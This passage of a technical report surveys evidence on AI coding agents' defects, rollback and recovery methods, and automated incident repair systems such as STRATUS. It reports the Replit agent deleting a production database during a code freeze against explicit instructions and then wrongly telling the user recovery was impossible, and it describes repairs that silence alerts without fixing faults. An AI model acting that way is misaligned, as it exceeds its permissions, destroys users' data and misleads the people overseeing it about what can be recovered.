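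Neither study isolates code that an agent wrote alone. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 agent pull requests and found that the agent had made all the substantive changes in 67.1%. An agent and a person had both contributed in 21.8%, and a person had made all the substantive changes in 6.2%.

### Defects that remain

Some faults stay in the code unfixed. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared how often bugs were introduced by 2,275 merged requests from agents and the same number from humans. The agents' requests introduced bugs about as often as the human ones or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. However, researchers usually identify changes that introduce bugs by working back from known bugs, which misses any that nobody has found.

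Static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it, can find problems before anyone reports them. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found that 22.7% of the issues introduced by AI coding assistants were still in the code. Some of the commits came from agents working alone, and others from developers using an assistant.

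Liu and colleagues ran analysis tools on the code before and after 302,579 commits marked as AI-written in 6,299 repositories. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. The tools found 484,366 issues in all. The researchers could determine whether 464,900 of them were still in the latest version of the code, and 105,364 were.

Of these issues, 89.3% were code smells, such as unused variables or error handling that hides the cause of a failure. Another 6.0% were bugs that could make the program fail, and 4.7% concerned security. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 issues by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms. Developers did not necessarily repair the 77.3% that disappeared, because an issue can also vanish when somebody deletes the surrounding code.

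A similar share of issues remained whether they were less than three months old (21.3%) or more than nine months old (22.8%). This suggests that most issues that disappear do so early, although the older and newer commits may differ in other ways.

The data contain only AI-marked commits, so the 22.7% figure cannot show whether issues introduced by people last for more or less time. These commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

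A case from this research shows why the length of the observation period matters. In Firecrawl, a popular open-source project, Devin added a function call that used an undefined variable, so the program would fail whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed the fault 42 days later.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Public repositories rarely show what happens when a whole organisation starts to use agents. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company provided AI coding tools without limits on use, and by April 2026 about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

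In early 2025, active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 they opened 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for company-wide changes, they estimated that output was 1.46 times as high after adoption. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

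The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that were not merged rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. According to a model of the effect of AI use, each developer's reverts rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold.

Unlike the revert rate defined earlier, this one counts pull requests that undo something without linking each to the change it undid, so it cannot show whether AI-written changes needed reverting more often than others. The paper also reports that AI-labelled requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts after June 2025. This means only that developers made most reverts without the AI label.

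The check on follow-up fixes has a similar weakness. In the week after an AI-labelled request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so these authors seem to have been busier in general. After allowing for that, the difference was 0.3 points (p = 0.78), which could easily be chance. But that p-value implies a margin of about two points either way, so the check could have missed a gap at the company as large as the one between agents and people in the AIDev comparison, which was 1.3 points over 30 days. The check also misses repairs by colleagues and has no data on which files a fix changed.

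### What a flat revert rate can mean

A revert happens only if a change is harmful, somebody finds out, and the team decides to undo the change instead of correcting it. For harmful changes, the revert rate is therefore

Revert rate = h × d × r

where h is the share of merged changes that are harmful, d is the share of those that somebody detects, and r is the share of detected ones that the team reverts. Suppose that 4% of the shop's changes are harmful, that the team detects three-quarters of them, and that it reverts two-thirds of those. The revert rate is 2%. If the harmful share doubles to 8% while the team detects only half and reverts half of those, the rate is still 2%.

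He and colleagues argue that if weaker review had let more faults through, reverts and fixes should have increased after merging. The argument is persuasive for faults that customers or monitoring systems notice quickly. Developers will probably revert a release that stops people from logging in, however little review it had.

Detection of less obvious faults may have fallen. The share of pull requests with any human review dropped from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment dropped from 39% to 21%. Developers who have not read a change are less likely to recognise its effects when something odd happens later.

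Teams may also have reverted less often because agents made corrections easier. Bug-fix pull requests per developer at this company rose 2.6 times according to the model, much more than reverts did. Some of those fixes may have corrected new AI-written code, and others may have cleared old bugs that nobody previously had time to fix. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they could not distinguish the two.

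Work also shifted toward newer repositories. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the gain was not statistically significant. If the newer repositories had fewer users or simpler code, the overall revert rate could stay flat even if changes to the older code became riskier.

Rapid growth in merges also lowers the measured revert rate, because reverts come after merges. If a team merges 1,000 changes in one month and 1,500 in the next, and reverts 3% of each month's changes a month later, the second month has 30 reverts and 1,500 merges, a measured rate of 2%.

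The company's figures are therefore reasonable evidence against a surge in obvious breakages, and He and colleagues claim little more than that. They say their measures miss defects, production incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Incident counts and a random audit of merged changes would help show whether quality is stable or problems are going undetected.

### Figures for whole organisations

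DORA's 2025 report found that organisations with more AI adoption delivered software faster but less stably, with more failed releases and unplanned rework. This is compatible with the flat revert rate, because a team that fixes each failure with a hotfix instead of a revert would look less stable by DORA's measures without any change in its revert rate.

DORA's result comes from a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals who described their own work. It covers all kinds of AI use and shows an association that may not be causal. For example, teams under pressure to release quickly might both adopt more AI and have more failures. The survey therefore doesn't show how much of the instability came from AI-written changes, let alone from agents' decisions.

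CircleCI, which sells a pipeline product, measured how often pipeline runs succeed on the main branch, the shared version of the code that teams release from. In its 2026 figures, 70.8% of these runs succeeded. After a failed run, the pipeline took an average of 72 minutes to pass again. If the shop's main branch failed five separate times in a day and each recovery took that long, it would be broken for six hours.

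These failures happen in the build and test steps, and many of them never reach customers. A flaky test lowers the success rate even when the code has no fault, and a good new test can lower it by catching an old fault. CircleCI's figures show how often code fails after teams have merged it, but they do not separate AI-written changes from others, so they do not show whether agents caused the failures.

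### Public repositories and company code

Findings from public repositories may not apply to companies. Colleagues in a company usually agree on a task before anyone starts it, while an open-source maintainer may receive changes that nobody asked for or that duplicate other work. This may be one reason why at least 85% of pull requests were merged at the company that He and colleagues studied, compared with 71.5% of the agents' pull requests in AIDev. But the company's rate includes work by people, so the two rates do not compare the same agents in two settings.

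The public studies cover many projects, and other researchers can check the individual changes. But the studies have little information about what happened in production. For example, a repository may contain a library whose users run it on their own machines and never report a failure. AIDev also ends in August 2025, before the release of the newer models that the company's developers could use by early 2026.

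A company can combine its records of code, AI use and incidents, but those records can disagree. Of the 113 developers at the company in the study who had never used AI according to the tool logs, 36 had opened at least one pull request with the AI label. Outsiders cannot check the results because the data are private. Meta's RADAR figures include production incidents, but only for changes already selected as low-risk.

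If an organization links every revert, fix and incident to the decision record for the original merge, it can compare agents with people on similar tasks in the same repositories and count the failures in changes that nobody reverted.

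## Rolling back code, data and outside effects

A team can seldom undo an agent's wrong decision with a single command, because its effects need separate remedies. Suppose the online shop's agent promotes a faulty release and the team restores the old version an hour later. Checkout works again, but the database still holds the orders that the faulty version wrote, the agent's task list still shows the release as live, and 40 customers have received emails with the wrong delivery price.

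| What needs undoing | What restores it | Usual speed | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released version | A feature flag, a switch of traffic, or redeploying the old version | Seconds to minutes | Sound changes in the same release |
| Stored data | A backup, or a correction of the damaged rows | Minutes to hours | With a backup, everything written since |
| Agent's working state | A checkpoint of its files, conversation and memory | Seconds to minutes | Later work, and any record of why the attempt failed |
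| Effects in outside systems | Nothing, although compensation can offset some of them | Hours to days | Fees, time and customers' goodwill |

### What each kind of rollback can restore

The released version is usually the easiest part to restore. If the faulty change has a feature flag, the team can turn it off in seconds and keep the rest of the release. Otherwise, the speed depends on how the team deploys. In a blue/green deployment, the old version keeps running in a complete second environment. Spring's *Zero Downtime Deployment with a Database* (2016) explains that the team then only has to point the router back at the old environment. AWS's *re:Invent 2025* notes that the team pays more during the deployment because it runs two environments.

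A rolling deployment is cheaper because it replaces the servers in groups, but undoing it means replacing them all again. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* gives the typical limit for one group as 33% of the servers. If each group takes five minutes to start, the shop needs about 15 minutes to restore the old version everywhere. Stopping a canary is quicker because only a few servers run the new version.

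Restoring stored data takes more care because customers keep adding to it. *Data recovery*, by Replit, whose agent builds and runs apps for users, describes two common methods. Point-in-time recovery keeps a continuous history, for seven days by default, and can return the database to any second in that period. Daily backups cost less but offer only one restore point a day. Both methods replace the live data. If the shop takes 50 orders an hour and restores the database to two hours earlier, it loses the records of 100 orders that customers have already paid for.

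When a faulty release damages only some rows, the shop can open the earlier data separately and copy back just those rows. This keeps the newer orders, but someone has to work out which rows the release damaged. Neon, which hosts Replit's production databases, can create a branch showing the database as it was at a chosen moment, without copying the whole database.

The agent's working state is easy to overlook. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) includes the agent's memories, task lists, permissions, credentials and open commitments in this state. If the shop restores release 411 but leaves the task list alone, the agent may carry on with the next step of release 412. If the shop restores the agent's state to before release 412, the agent has no record of the failure and may try the same thing again. An old snapshot could also bring back a permission that the shop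 has since withdrawn. The shop should therefore keep decision records and permissions outside what a rollback restores, and tell the agent afterwards what went wrong.

Few tools support rollback. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works and found that they covered storing and retrieving agents' state more than governing or recovering it. They call rollback "the rarest capability".

### A release that changes a database table

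Released code and stored data depend on each other, so restoring only one can make a failure worse. Suppose the shop's orders table has a column called `delivery_price`, which holds text such as "4.95". In release 430, an agent replaces it with `delivery_pence`, which stores the same price as 495, a whole number of pence, and adds code that uses the new column.

Database changes can cause trouble even before anyone wants to roll back. Barnett's *Backward compatible database changes* explains that code and a database schema (the definition of its tables and columns) cannot change at the same moment. If the schema changes first, the old code queries a column that no longer exists. A canary release to 5% of visitors doesn't protect the other 95%, because they use the same database.

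Suppose the shop accepts a short outage and completes the release. Two hours later, some customers cannot pay because of an unrelated fault in release 430, so the agent restores release 429. That version still queries the `delivery_price` column, which no longer exists, so the database returns an error and every checkout fails. Restoring the database as well would bring the column back but lose two hours of orders. Converting the column back would keep the orders, but someone would have to write and test the conversion during an outage.

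A change that causes no error can be even more harmful. If release 430 had kept the old column name but stored "495" in it, release 429 would have read this as £495.

Replit's *Production Databases* lists several other changes that break existing code, including removing a column, tightening a constraint and adding a required field without a default value. In the last case, the old code doesn't fill in the new field, so the database rejects every order that code tries to save.

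The remedy is to make the change in stages that both the old and new code can handle. Barnett calls this pattern "expand, migrate, and contract" and divides it into six steps. If the shop had used it from the start, the releases would have looked like this:

| Step | What the shop does | Column read | Columns written | Earliest release it can safely restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds an empty `delivery_pence` column | Old | Old | 429 |
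| 2 | Deploys release 430, which writes to both columns | Old | Both | 429 |
| 3 | Fills in the new column for existing orders | Old | Both | 429 |
| 4 | Deploys release 431, which reads the new column | New | Both | 429 |
| 5 | Deploys release 432, which stops writing to the old column | New | New | 431 |
| 6 | Deletes the old column | New | New | 432 |

Until step 5, every order has a price in the old column, so even release 429 works. If the shop goes back to release 429, the orders it takes while running that release will have no value in the new column, and the shop must repeat step 3 before moving forward again. After step 5, new orders have no price in the old column, so releases 429 and 430 can no longer display them correctly. After step 6, release 431 fails too, because it writes to a column that no longer exists.

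The shop should therefore delay step 5 until it is confident it won't need the older releases. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes a similar practice at Amazon for changes to data formats. Engineers first deploy code that can read both the old and new formats but still writes the old one, and check that every server has received it. They then usually wait a few days before deploying code that writes the new format. The team can roll back either deployment by itself, but once data exists in the new format, the team cannot return to the version that ran before both deployments.

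Columns with fixed rules need extra steps. *Performing complex schema changes in production* (2016) describes how a team at GOV.UK, the British government's website, replaced a text column with a number column in a table of 5 million login events. Adding a column in the ordinary way would have locked the table for about a minute. The site could not have recorded login attempts during that time, and requests timed out after 15 seconds, so people could not have logged in. Instead, the team used a tool that built a changed copy of the table in the background and kept it up to date. The team then wrote to both columns, filled in the older rows and switched its support pages to the new column.

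The team had to make two more changes before it could delete the old column without an outage. The database did not allow the column to be empty, so the team first gave it a default value. The software framework would also have kept including the column whenever it saved a row, so the team then deployed a setting that made the framework ignore it. An agent that checked only its own code for references to the column might have missed the framework's references.

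AWS recommends testing rollback as well as deployment. Engineers deploy the new version to about half of the servers in a test environment, then to the rest, and finally reverse the process, with realistic traffic throughout. The test has to include several servers and the same gradual deployment as production, so that the old and new versions run side by side. At Amazon, one faulty change passed testing because each test service had only one server, and another passed because the team updated all the test servers at once.

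Some incompatibilities are hard to see in the code. In one of AWS's examples, servers send each other a signal every five seconds and close the connection if none arrives. A developer makes the seemingly trivial change of raising the interval to ten seconds, and during the deployment the old servers start to disconnect from the new ones.

An agent with permission to roll back therefore needs to know the earliest release it can safely restore, which the pipeline should update after each schema change. A high confidence score doesn't replace this information, because the agent may be right that release 430 is faulty and still cause a larger outage by restoring release 429.

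### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state that a person or agent can return to. For apps that agents build, Neon recommends saving the code and the database together, because combining code from one day with data from another can break queries and cause migrations to fail.

Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes checkpoints that Replit's agent creates after completing a feature or reaching another milestone. Each includes the project's files and settings, the conversation, the agent's memory and the database contents. After going back to an earlier checkpoint, the user can move forward again to a later one. If the user makes new changes first, the later checkpoints become a separate branch of the history.

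These checkpoints cover development only. According to Replit, rolling back to one never changes the production database, and restoring that database doesn't change the code. To return a live app to an earlier moment, the user has to restore the database, roll back to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again. Between those steps the code and data may not match, so a team using this method should expect an interruption.

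Restoring a checkpoint also undoes all later changes to what it covers, no matter who made them. If the agent introduces a fault at 10:00 and a colleague fixes something else in the same workspace at 10:30, returning to the 9:55 checkpoint removes both the fault and the colleague's fix.

### Cordon and staged effects

Delaying an effect is often easier than undoing it. A database transaction groups changes so that all of them take effect or none do. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) extends this idea to an agent's whole task. Its research prototype intercepts the agent's tool calls before they change anything.

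Suppose the shop's agent has to correct the delivery price for 40 customers. It edits a settings file, writes a note for the support team and prepares an email to each customer. Cordon handles the task in four steps:

1. It makes the file changes in a shadow copy of the workspace. The agent can read its own changes there, but they don't affect the real files.
2. It puts the emails in an outbox, with a record of each recipient, the information used to write the message and any approval it needs.
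3. It checks the files, emails and permissions together against the shop's policy.
4. If the task passes, Cordon commits it by copying the changes to the real workspace and sending the emails. If the task fails, Cordon discards the changes and cancels the emails.

Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. In the main example from Chen and colleagues, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Reading logs and sending updates are both normal, but together they could leak the key. Cordon tracks which information went into the summary, so it can stop the message even if the key no longer appears word for word.

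Cordon also has to handle crashes. Before committing, it writes a list of the changes and emails it is about to release, and after a crash it uses this list to complete or reverse the file changes. If the crash happened while a command was running, a person has to review the task, because Cordon cannot determine how far the command got. Each outgoing action carries an idempotency key, an identifier that helps prevent the same action from happening twice. Cordon repeats an action only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete.

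The team tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each included a harmful effect. With no protection, all 45 effects went through. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The team built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score shows that the design works as intended, but not how it would handle mistakes nobody anticipated.

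A separate test compared Cordon's rollback with commands from Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. It used five scripted failures and no language model, with 15 trials in total.

| Method | Median rollback time | Median time including the failed step and a final check | Median differences left behind | Trials in which work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 179 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
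| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Restoring tracked files with Git left new, untracked files in place. Adding the clean command removed most of these, but it did not restore changed file permissions, so one of the five failures remained unsolved.

Cordon takes 4.17 milliseconds to discard changes that never reached the real workspace, but it does much of the work beforehand, and the whole sequence took longer than with Git. The figure is a poor guide to how quickly a team could restore a production service, because the shop would still need its 15 minutes to replace the servers. The more useful result is that the work could continue after every rollback.

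Cordon also slows some tasks down. When the team approved every risky action, the average task took 31.35 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 25.55. On samples from two standard tests of ordinary agent work, success rates were about the same with and without Cordon.

Cordon cannot reverse an email, payment, network request or other outside action after releasing it. It can only keep a record for an audit or for compensation. Its protection also doesn't cover changes it cannot observe, such as those made by unsupported plugins, tools with hidden side effects or outside services that change on their own. Cordon blocks some of these operations and records others as having crossed its boundary.

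Cordon treats a committed task as finished, so it cannot automatically undo the task if the shop discovers three days later that the decision was wrong. Holding outside actions for review also has limits. The shop can hold an email for an hour, but it cannot hold a parcel booking if the agent needs the carrier's tracking number to continue.

### Sagas and compensation

When an effect cannot wait, the shop can plan how to offset it. One way is to use a saga, a sequence of steps that each have a planned compensating action. If the fourth step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for steps three, two and one, in that order. Chen and colleagues attribute the idea to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem.

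Suppose the shop's agent processes a backlog of orders:

| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the item | Release it | Another customer saw "out of stock" and left |
| Charge the card | Refund the payment | A processing fee, and a delay before the money arrives |
| Book the parcel | Cancel the booking | A cancellation fee |
| Email the customer | Send a correction | The customer has read the first email |

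If the parcel booking fails, the saga undoes the earlier steps in reverse order, refunding the card and then releasing the item. If the email step fails after the carrier has accepted the booking, the shop should cancel the parcel before it releases the item. Otherwise it might sell something that is already on its way to somebody else.

Compensation leaves the system in an acceptable state, which is not always the state it was in before. The order history should show both the charge and the refund, because if the charge were deleted, the shop's accounts would no longer match the bank's. Other people may also act on the intermediate state. If a warehouse worker packs the item before the saga releases it, someone has to physically return it to the shelf.

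Compensating actions can fail too. The customer's card may have expired, or the network may drop the reply, leaving it unclear whether the refund went through. The shop needs an idempotency key for each refund so that a second attempt doesn't pay the customer twice. If repeated attempts fail, a person has to take over.

Many compensating actions also have a deadline. The shop can cancel a parcel until the carrier collects it, but a review of the agent's decision may come the next day. For each action an agent can take, the shop should know how long it can offset the effect, and it should check riskier decisions before that time runs out. It should also put the steps that are hardest to offset near the end, so that they don't run if an earlier step fails.

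Someone has to write and test these actions in advance. This is more work than letting an agent choose a repair after a failure, but the team doesn't have to rely on the agent that made the mistake to improvise a fix.

### Recovery reports from 50 agent systems

These methods seem sound in theory, but there is little evidence that they protect agents' users as well in practice. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, searched for public evidence on 50 systems up to 9 November 2026. The systems were 26 coding harnesses (programs such as Claude Code and Codex that run a model and carry out its tool calls), 12 platforms for long-running agents, and 12 research systems with a recovery method.

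The study found 128 reports of someone using a recovery mechanism in a real task, counting at most one per mechanism in each system. Of these, 19 described full recovery, 54 partial recovery and 45 failure, while the other 10 had unclear results. All 128 came from the harnesses and platforms, because no research system had a public report of this kind.

| Mechanism | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
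| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Logs used for recovery | 25 | 7 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Retries, sandboxes and validation checks combined | 39 | 3 |
| Compensation for outside effects | 0 | 0 |

Mechanisms that restore an earlier state performed worst. Resuming from a checkpoint failed in 13 of the 27 reports and worked only partly in another 13. Some users had to delete leftover lock files by hand, and others had sessions resume without their settings. Rollback fully recovered the task in one of 15 reports.

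Individual cases show that a mechanism can work as designed and still cause a loss. A user of Aider, a coding tool, ran its undo command after a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work as well. In Kilo Code, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. A Gemini CLI user chose "allow always" when a package installation got stuck, and the agent then ran a command that deleted files from the user's home folders.

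Logs did better, with seven full recoveries and no outright failures. They don't restore anything themselves, but they helped people find out what had happened and repair the damage. This supports keeping the decision record even in systems with automatic rollback. Approvals and interruptions also led to seven full recoveries, but nine attempts failed.

None of the harnesses or platforms offered compensation for an agent's effects on outside systems. Two platforms, Langflow and Letta, could clean up some of their own writes after a later step failed. Compensation had been described for six of the 12 research systems and evaluated for three. Hapuarachchi found no public evidence that any of the research systems' recovery guarantees had worked in real use.

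The 128 reports can show how recovery fails, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. For 98 of them, the only evidence from users was a GitHub issue, and people usually open an issue when something breaks. Someone whose undo command works has little reason to report it.

The method also adds uncertainty. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, classified the evidence separately and agreed on its strength in 298 of 400 cases. In 35 cases they agreed that somebody had used a mechanism but disagreed about the result. That is a large number compared with the final set of reports, equal to more than a quarter of its size. Other steps, including settling disagreements, relied on AI agents too. Hapuarachchi checked every final label, but no second person checked them independently. He declares that he co-wrote one of the research systems.

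These reports mostly cover agents' own workspaces and sessions. They do not show how often companies succeed in rolling back production releases, which depends on practices such as the staged database changes described above.

### The Replit database deletion

The best-known public case of an agent deleting production data happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the production database the day before, during a code freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces his posts and a screenshot in which the agent confirmed that it had run a database command without permission.

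SaaStr's own account, *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes. It ran the destructive commands after some database queries returned no results. Lemkin's team had not realised that the app used the same database for development and live data. A mistake in development could therefore destroy live records.

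When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. It said recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and later posted that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

Replit's rollback feature existed before the deletion. Neon had already described how it could return an app's database to any point in a recent period, typically up to seven days. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes a description in which rollback included database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that backups were available and that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation.

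SaaStr called the agent's answer a lie. But Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reported that Lemkin also thought the agent might not have known about the recovery options. The missing documentation could explain the false answer without any intent to deceive.

Accounts differ on what Lemkin permanently lost. Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the app was a demonstration containing real data, and that he lost around 100 hours of work. SaaStr gives 100 hours as the time spent building the app before the deletion, and describes the data recovery as successful.

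Masad called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began to separate development and production databases, gave the agent access to its documentation and started work on a mode that would let users plan without changing anything. NDTV reported that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

Replit's agent can no longer edit a production database directly. However, Replit says that when a user publishes an app, changes the agent has made to the structure of the development database also apply to production. If the agent deletes a column in development, publishing the app can therefore delete that column from the production database. Users can first test the change in a temporary copy of the production database.

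Lemkin's recovery depended on someone testing the agent's claim. If he had believed it for more than a week, the history needed for the rollback might have expired. A team should therefore look up its recovery options in a source the agent doesn't control and practise using them before an incident. Each month, the shop could restore the previous night's backup to a separate database, run the current release against it and record how long this takes.

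## Automated repair and checking that it worked

Restoring a backup or an old release repairs a system only if somebody knows what went wrong and which earlier state was sound. An agent on call for a live service has to work out both itself, choose between a rollback and other repairs, and then check whether the repair worked.

### The repair loop

Suppose the online shop's delivery-price service has a memory leak, meaning it never frees the memory it used for old prices. It uses 2 GB when it starts and another 1 GB every hour. After six hours it reaches its 8 GB limit and crashes, so the checkout page can no longer show delivery prices.

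The loop begins with detection, usually by an alert. Here the alert fires when more than 1% of checkout requests fail. The agent then diagnoses the problem from the telemetry and finds that the service ran out of memory. It doesn't always need to know the full cause before it acts. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a team that moves work off a faulty machine and finds the broken part later.

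Next, the agent proposes repairs, such as restarting the service, giving it more memory or rolling back the release. Some designs limit what it can propose. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), one agent diagnoses the problem, a second plans the repair and a third looks for safer alternatives. The plan can use only seven types of action, and a separate component checks it before anything runs. If the plan fails the check, the planner gets the error message and can try again up to three times. These limits prevent the agent from improvising a command that deletes a database, but it can still restart the wrong service.

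Before acting, the agent or a separate tool should estimate the blast radius, meaning how much of the system the action can affect if it goes wrong. Restarting the price service might interrupt checkout for 20 seconds, while restarting the shared order database would also stop the warehouse.

After the repair, the shop needs a health signal that the agent does not control. It could run a separate program that places a test order every minute and compares the delivery price with the carrier's. The agent can read the results but has no permission to change the program, its limits or its log. If more test orders fail than before the repair, the pipeline undoes the repair. The shop therefore has to save test results from before the repair.

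### When the alarm stops but the fault remains

The simplest repair for the price service is a restart. The memory empties, checkout recovers and the alert clears within a minute, but the service crashes again six hours later. If the agent restarts it each time, it will log about 120 successful repairs in a month, all for the same fault. A team that judged repairs by whether the alert cleared would count every one as a success.

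A restart at least keeps the shop running while somebody fixes the leak, but other repairs can clear an alert without helping customers.

| Repair | Why the alert clears | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the price service | The memory is empty again | The leak will cause another crash in six hours |
| Raise the alert's limit from 1% to 5% | 3% of requests fail, which is now below the limit | The same customers cannot order |
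| Stop the price service | It receives no requests, so it reports no errors | Nobody can see a delivery price |
| Show a price of zero when the lookup fails | Every request succeeds | The shop pays for the delivery |

The test order would catch the last two, and also the second if it failed often enough. The test order would pass after the restart, so the shop also needs to keep watching for longer than the fault takes to return. The shop should link repeated alerts from the same service and keep the incident open until somebody has removed the cause.

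A check can also miss a fault because it tests the wrong layer. In one of the STRATUS tests, a service was running the wrong program file. The first check found every pod (a running copy of a program) healthy, and the agent would have stopped there if that had been the only check. But a second check sent 117 requests, and 115 failed. The agent kept looking, found the wrong file and replaced it, and then none of 120 requests failed.

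### How STRATUS limits the damage from a bad repair

STRATUS is a research system that repairs cloud services without human intervention. It works with Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, and divides the work among four agents. The detection agent notices a failure, the diagnosis agent looks for its location and cause, the mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair, and the undo agent reverses the repair if necessary. The detection and diagnosis agents can read information from the service but can't change it. A fixed program controls which agent runs next.

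Its central safety rule is called transactional no-regression. To apply it, STRATUS needs a number for how bad things are:

Severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service targets + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ reflect how much each kind of trouble matters, and a complete outage counts as infinite severity. The mitigation agent records the state of the system, runs a group of commands and measures the severity again. If the severity has not increased, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

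In one of the paper's examples, the agent takes a machine out of service and moves its work elsewhere. Severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move but ends at 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, the agent installs a faulty version of a program and severity rises from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the change, which returns severity to 15.

Chen and colleagues prove that severity never ends above its starting level, however many repairs the agent tries. A repair that stays in place did not raise it, and undoing any other repair brings back the earlier state. The same argument then applies to the next attempt. The proof depends on three assumptions:

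- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- Undo restores the earlier state exactly.
- Each group of commands has a maximum length, which the team set at 20.

STRATUS enforces the first assumption with a lock, but the lock covers only its own agents. An engineer who changes a setting during a repair could lose that change when the undo agent restores the old state.

To meet the second assumption, STRATUS refuses any action it can't reverse, or replaces it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup location instead of deleting it. Before each change, it saves the current definition of the affected part on a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. To undo a repair, it works back through the stack and tells Kubernetes to restore each saved definition. This is quick and doesn't disturb unrelated parts of the system. But the researchers concede that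 perfect undo remains difficult when an application keeps its own data or deals with outside systems, for the reasons that make any rollback incomplete.

The third assumption limits how long an attempt can hold the lock. A low limit would make the agent safer but less capable. In the team's tests, the version using OpenAI's GPT-4o solved no problems when allowed three steps in total and about 54% when allowed ten. Allowing more than 15 steps helped little.

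The guarantee has three limits. The proof assumes the system does not change while the agents are only reading, but a memory leak gets worse even when no one acts. The guarantee also covers only the severity before and after each attempt. In the example of the faulty program, severity doubled before the undo, and customers would have experienced that even though the other agents did not see it. The rule also accepts any restart that clears an alert, because that lowers the severity, even if the fault remains.

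STRATUS therefore stops only when the original alert has cleared, user requests succeed, and the pods and storage are healthy. These checks would catch a stopped price service, but not a leak that takes six hours to return.

### Results on AIOpsLab and ITBench

The team tested STRATUS on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which run a small cloud application and break it on purpose for an agent to fix. The benchmarks use different criteria for a successful repair. AIOpsLab treats detection, location, diagnosis and repair as separate problems, and checks a repair by inspecting the running application after the agent reports that it has finished. ITBench defines success by the alerts. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *ITBench*, state that the ultimate goal in resolving an incident is to clear the events that triggered it. Their own agents resolved 13.8% of the reliability incidents.

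| Version, using GPT-4o | AIOpsLab (13 repairs) | ITBench (18 repairs) |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, retrying without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Best earlier agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved nine problems when it could undo a failed repair before trying again, but only three when it had to start each new attempt from whatever the last one had left behind. Failed repairs had often made the system harder to fix. This is good evidence for undoing failed repairs, although it comes from only 13 problems.

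On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. Eight of the nine problems that STRATUS solved there were flawed because the software that caused the fault lost track of a pod when the pod restarted, so restarting the pods removed the fault and cleared the alert. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix a real misconfiguration or hardware defect, which would persist. STRATUS solved one of the other ten problems, so its 50% success rate is weak evidence of how well it repairs lasting faults.

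The comparison with earlier agents on ITBench is also loose, because the STRATUS team took the older agent's result from the ITBench paper instead of running it again. On AIOpsLab problems, STRATUS took an average of 13.5 minutes, compared with under four for the best earlier agent, because it often needed several attempts.

### Newer models and harder faults

The most detailed newer results come from *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 90 problems, including 34 from AIOpsLab and ITBench. "SRE" stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping live systems running. Several of SREGym's creators also worked on STRATUS, one of the agents they tested.

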